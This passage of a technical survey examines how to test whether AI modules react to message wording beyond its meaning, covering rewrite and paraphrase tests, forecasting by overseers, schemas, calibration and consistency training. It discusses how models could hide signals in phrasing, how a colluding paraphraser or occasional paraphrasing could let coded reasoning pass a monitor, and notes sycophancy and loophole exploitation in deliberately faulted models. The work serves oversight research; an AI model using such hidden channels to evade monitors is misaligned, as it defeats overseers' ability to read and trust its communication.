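| "The dog is eating the apples" | 166 | 83% |
| "The apples are being eaten by the dog" | 153 | 76.5% |
| "Animal: the dog" and, on a new line, "Action: eats the apples" | 118 | 59% |

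The two batches of the original differ by three points, though nothing changed between them. At rates near 80%, chance alone often produces differences of up to about eight points between batches of this size. Three of the rewrites are well within that distance of the original's combined rate of 80.5%. The labelled version is 21.5 points below it, more than five times the standard error. Testing four rewrites raises the chance of a false alarm, so the tester should divide the usual 5% significance threshold by four. The labelled version's difference is still clearly significant at that stricter threshold.

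If the describer used all five forms equally often, the interpretation gap for this message would be about 0.03 bits. If it never used labels and used the other four equally often, the estimate would fall to about 0.002 bits, roughly what chance alone would produce.

Counting replies doesn't work when the receiver writes long answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose collecting the same number of replies to each version and scoring how similar they are in meaning. One set of scores compares replies to the original with each other, and another compares them with replies to the rewrite. If the rewrite has no effect, the two sets should look alike. To see whether a difference could be chance, the tester shuffles all the replies between the two groups and recalculates it many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles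 give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

so 9 out of 999 shuffles would give 0.01. Rauba and colleagues point out that a non-significant result means only that the similarity score detected no change. "The animal is eating fruit" and "The animal is not eating fruit" share most of their words, and a score that rated them as similar would miss the change that matters most.

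*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) notes that ordinary tests often report a significant change after a rewording that should be irrelevant. It treats these results as false alarms, so it compares a new query with a whole set of irrelevant rewordings. Someone studying the interpretation gap, however, wants to measure the changes that such rewordings cause. With enough runs, even a half-point difference becomes significant, so the size of the effect is more informative than the p-value.

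Checking that rewrites preserve the original meaning can eliminate many of them. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, used a model from outside the tested families to paraphrase 450 problems, and only 275 paraphrases passed the checks. None of the eleven tested models' scores changed significantly on these paraphrases after correction for the number of tests. *EngTrace* also reran four of the models on unchanged problems. For two of them, paraphrasing changed the score by more than the variation between reruns, which had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

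### Changing one feature or the receiver

The labelled version of the dog message differs from the original in its labels and its line break. To measure the effect of each, the tester can send two more versions: the plain sentence with a line break after "dog", and the labelled text on one line. If the answerer says "Yes" 79% of the time to the plain sentence with the line break and 61% of the time to the labelled text on one line, the labels account for most of the drop.

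To show that labels matter more than other edits would, the tester also needs comparison edits of the same size. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase each prompt, trying up to 50 times, until the share of tokens it changed was within half a percentage point of the share changed by the edit under study. They used such paraphrases as baselines when they repeated an earlier study that had found racial disparities in models' recommendations about pain treatment. The baseline edits produced significant effects matching four of the five significant demographic effects.

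Sending the same messages to an unrelated model shows whether an effect is specific to one receiver. If a second answerer outputs "Yes" equally often for all five versions, the sensitivity to labels is specific to the original answerer. Changing the receiver can also reveal a private convention between modules trained together, as it did for the speakers that failed with held-out listeners.

Success with a new receiver is harder to interpret. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tested models on increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning. On competition mathematics, receivers that had to answer immediately succeeded largely because the text already stated the answer. On a broad set of academic questions, their own competence mattered more. The tester should therefore also run the new receiver without the message. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) makes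 this comparison and classifies each case by whether the other model's reasoning corrected a wrong answer, made a correct answer wrong, or did neither.

### Asking people to predict the answer

In another test, overseers read the message and the question, then estimate the probability of each reply. Suppose they put the chance of "Yes" at 95% for both the plain sentence and the labelled version. If a forecast is $f$ and the true rate is $p$, the forecast's average squared error exceeds the lowest possible by $(f-p)^2$. This excess is 0.02 for the plain sentence and 0.13 for the labelled version. The overseers are overconfident about both, but much more about the labelled version.

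This test can find problems that rewriting misses. If the answerer had learned to read an unusual meaning into the word "apples", every rewrite containing that word would have the same effect. The comparison would then show no difference, but the overseers' forecasts would still be wrong.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar test in which a model made the predictions. When it read a Llama model's reasoning, its predictions of that Llama model's answers improved by 24.0 points, and its predictions of other models' answers improved by 18.2 points on average. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to the Llama model. People might get less from the same text than the predicting model did.

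### The paraphrase test of written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an early version of the rewriting test to check whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers helps because of its content or because of information encoded in its phrasing. Their main model, from Anthropic, had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

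The team had another model paraphrase the beginning of each piece of reasoning without showing it the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the correct answer. The original model then continued reasoning from the paraphrase and answered. The team paraphrased only the beginning because the last steps nearly always state the answer, which would survive any paraphrase. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tasks, so the team concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to explain the gains from reasoning.

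On most of the tasks, however, the reasoning gave little benefit that a paraphrase could remove. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra problems, but on the other seven tasks it added less than five points or lowered accuracy. The model also finished the reasoning in its own words, so it could have restored some of the phrasing that the paraphrase removed. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently see how the model reasoned, and that there may be explanations they did not test.

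Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, checked a test of this kind on models that they knew depended on surface form. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning in which a fixed codebook replaced numerals and key words, then measured how a paraphrase changed the probability of the model's original answer. If $p_o$ is the probability after the original reasoning and $p_r$ the probability after the paraphrase, the score is

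$$\frac{\log p_r - \log p_o}{-(\log p_r + \log p_o)}$$

A score of 0 means the paraphrase made no difference, and a score near −1 means it made the answer far less likely. The scores distinguished the coded models from ordinary ones, and two paraphrasing models gave similar results. On one task, though, the signal was clearest early in training and faded later.

The formula can make small effects look large. A fall from 90% to 50% gives −0.74, but a fall from 99% to 95% gives −0.67. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, and Liu and colleagues compared theirs with the same model's scores before the special training. The codebook was crude enough for a person to notice, so the results don't show how well the test would detect a subtle code.

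### What a null result leaves open

A receiver that responds the same way to every rewrite may still be reacting to something that none of the rewrites changed. In the dog example, all the rewrites were short and kept the words "dog" and "apples". If a model writes the rewrites, its habits may preserve other features without anyone noticing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) warns that a weak paraphraser may miss something important, while a strong one, such as a copy of the model under test, could cooperate with that model to preserve a hidden signal. It also warns that if paraphrasing happens only occasionally, a model has room to reason in code and then state the result in plain words, which a paraphrase would keep.

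The test can fail even when the models aren't cooperating, because two copies of a model may prefer the same expressions. It helps to use several paraphrasers from different model families, and to have people write some of the paraphrases. Translation changes a message more than paraphrasing does, but the rewrite tests on natural language autoencoders showed that even translation would miss a pair of modules that had swapped whole concepts.

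The number of runs and messages also limits what a test can detect. With 200 runs per version, the test would usually miss a real three-point effect. If 60 randomly chosen messages show no effect, as many as 5% of all messages could still have one (95% confidence). This matters because the effect may be concentrated in a few messages, as it was in Denamganaï's paraphrase test.

### Rewriting every message in a standard form

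A developer can add a module that rewrites every message in one standard form before the receiver gets it. If all messages with the same meaning come out as the same text, the receiver can't react to differences in form, so the interpretation gap is zero. The sender also can't pass on information through its choice of wording.

If the standard form for the dog message were the plain sentence, the answerer would say "Yes" 80.5% of the time, whatever the describer had written. If it used labels, the rate would be 59%, and the gap would still be zero. In either case, an overseer who knew the rate could predict how often the answerer would say "Yes" from the message's meaning alone. Rewriting messages into a standard form therefore makes the human reading more complete, even if a bad choice of form makes the answers worse.

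No single form is likely to be best for every message. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compared ways of training models to be less sensitive to prompts. It found that, on average, 54% of the variation due to wording depended on the combination of wording and question, so a wording that worked well for one question could work badly for another.

Paraphrasing often lowers accuracy only slightly. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase benchmark questions in three ways. The most harmful way lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score by 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2, but it lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrases may be easy for other models because they standardize the language. The neutral paraphrases that Siboni and colleagues tested between agents lowered accuracy by at most two points. These figures measure accuracy, so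 they don't show how much easier the receiver became to predict.

The rewriter adds a model call to every message and can make mistakes. It might drop a detail or rewrite capitals as "an angry customer", which would turn a difference in form into one of content. Withholding the receiver's question from the rewriter, as Lanham and colleagues did, removes one reason it might add material. The overseer should read the rewritten messages, since the receiver acts on those, and compare some of them with the originals.

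### Fixed schemas

A schema specifies which fields a message must contain and what may go in each. *OneVoice* (Charugundla, Liu and Xiong, 2026) presents one for agents that analyse speech. It gives every speaker and turn a stable identifier, and it distinguishes events that an agent looked for but did not find from events that no agent looked for. A program checks each record for errors, such as a word marked as ending after the sentence that contains it, and can send the record back to the agent for repair up to three times.

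In their tests, two agents analysed different aspects of a recording and a third combined the results. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the reported events were real with how many of the real events the agents reported:

| Task and model | Agents choose their own JSON | Schema | Schema and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting events in children's speech: GPT-5 mini | 0.265 | 0.868 | 0.873 |
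| Counting events: GPT-5.4 mini | 0.407 | 0.705 | 0.790 |
| Counting events: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.772 | 0.796 |
| Linking sounds to words: GPT-5 mini | 0.851 | 0.894 | 0.936 |
| Linking sounds: GPT-5.4 mini | 0.571 | 0.475 | 0.586 |
| Linking sounds: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.626 | 0.561 | 0.693 |

The largest gain came from stopping GPT-5 mini from reporting 1,151 events when there were only 206. On the linking task, the schema alone lowered the score for two of the three models, but adding the checker more than made up the loss. An agent could also earn a point for reporting the right number of events, even if it had found the wrong ones.

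These are mainly gains in accuracy from transmitting the right content, such as the better recall with JSON over several relays. A schema can also narrow the interpretation gap, because it fixes the order, labels and layout that a sender could otherwise vary. But a free-text field still lets the sender choose its words, and the checker verifies only the structure, not whether a person and the receiver would interpret the text the same way. The developer also has to design the fields in advance and may leave no place for an important fact they didn't expect.

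### Averaging and calibration

Another remedy is to run the receiver on several rewrites of the message and combine the answers. If four fresh rewrites of the dog message give an average "Yes" rate of 78%, adding the plain original brings the average to 78.5%, while adding the labelled one brings it to 74.2%. The difference due to labels falls from 21.5 points to 4.3, a fifth as much, because the original is only one of five inputs. The combined answer depends more on the meaning the versions share, so a human's reading of the message explains the answer more completely. But the receiver has to run five times, and any bias common to all the rewrites remains.

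*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with four other methods on 52 tasks, using eight open models with about 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples, and the main measure of sensitivity was the spread in accuracy over ten formats.

Averaging probabilities over formats significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models, but it also reduced accuracy because one bad format could lower the average. A majority vote is less vulnerable to a single bad format. On ten of the tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 points to 1.8 and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with no loss of accuracy.

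*Batch calibration* did better on the small models and cost almost nothing. It corrects a general preference for certain answers by subtracting each answer's average log-probability over a batch of $B$ inputs:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \Big[\log p(y|x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y|x_i)\Big]$$

If a layout makes "No" more likely for every question, the average includes that preference, so subtracting the average removes it. Calibration significantly reduced the spread on six models and raised average accuracy on all eight. It works only with a fixed set of answers, and it lost the most accuracy of any method when one answer was correct in 90% of cases, because it removed a real pattern as if it were a bias. In a system of modules, it would also need separate batches for each layout, because a single average over plain and labelled messages could not remove a preference that only the labels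 cause.

One method penalizes answers that change when random tokens change, and it ranked last on average for answer quality. The remaining two methods involved training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* notes that methods applied while a model is running leave its underlying sensitivity in place, so the problem returns if a developer stops using them.

### Training receivers to answer rewrites alike

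The simplest training method is to show the receiver the same task in many formats. Seleznyov and colleagues found that this gave the highest accuracy of the methods in their main comparison, partly because it trained on correct answers. But it reduced the spread across formats on only one of eight models and increased it on another. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below the untrained baseline.

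*Consistency training* rewards agreement directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give it a general form. If $\phi$ scores how well the outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two related inputs agree, training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ rewards good answers and $\lambda$ sets the weight on agreement. Without $\mathcal{L}$, an answerer could get a perfect score by saying "No" to everything. Developers can also require agreement inside the model, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the method to the model's attention weights.

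The results conflict. Seleznyov and colleagues found that adding a penalty for disagreement gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a method that doesn't need labelled answers. It takes the majority answer across 4 to 15 versions of a prompt as the target, skips questions without a majority, and pulls the less confident versions towards the more confident ones. Over 11 datasets, agreement between versions rose by 11.6% and F1 by 8.9%. When the team trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations.

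*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found that the benefits of a consistency penalty did not carry over from the training data to new tasks. The studies' scoring methods may explain part of the disagreement. Hejabi and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, which can hide sensitivity that appears when a model writes its answer freely, as most receivers do. The two methods also used different targets.

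Different wordings of a task often push a model's weights in opposite directions during training, so the thesis instead proposes keeping only the changes that agree with the majority direction. In a small Llama model, the directions conflicted for 57% of the trainable parameters. The method roughly halved the variation between wordings on two small models, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on one of them. The advantage disappeared on the two larger models, which used low-rank adaptation. In one example, a model trained with the method gave the same wrong answer to every wording.

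If consistency training works on the messages a sender actually writes, it makes the human reading more complete, because the receiver responds to what those messages have in common. It can also strengthen bad habits that are already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models they had deliberately given faults. Training generally made the models less likely to exploit loopholes in how tasks were scored, but it increased *sycophancy*, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Several methods compared repeated samples or answer formats rather than rewrites, and retraining on the model's own outputs seems to explain much of the effect on the other faults.

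The choice of rewrites also matters. If the training pairs included "The dog is eating the apples" and "The dog may be eating the apples" as equivalents, the answerer would learn to ignore uncertainty in the describer's message. Its answers would become more consistent, but an overseer who read "may" as expressing uncertainty would be worse at predicting them.
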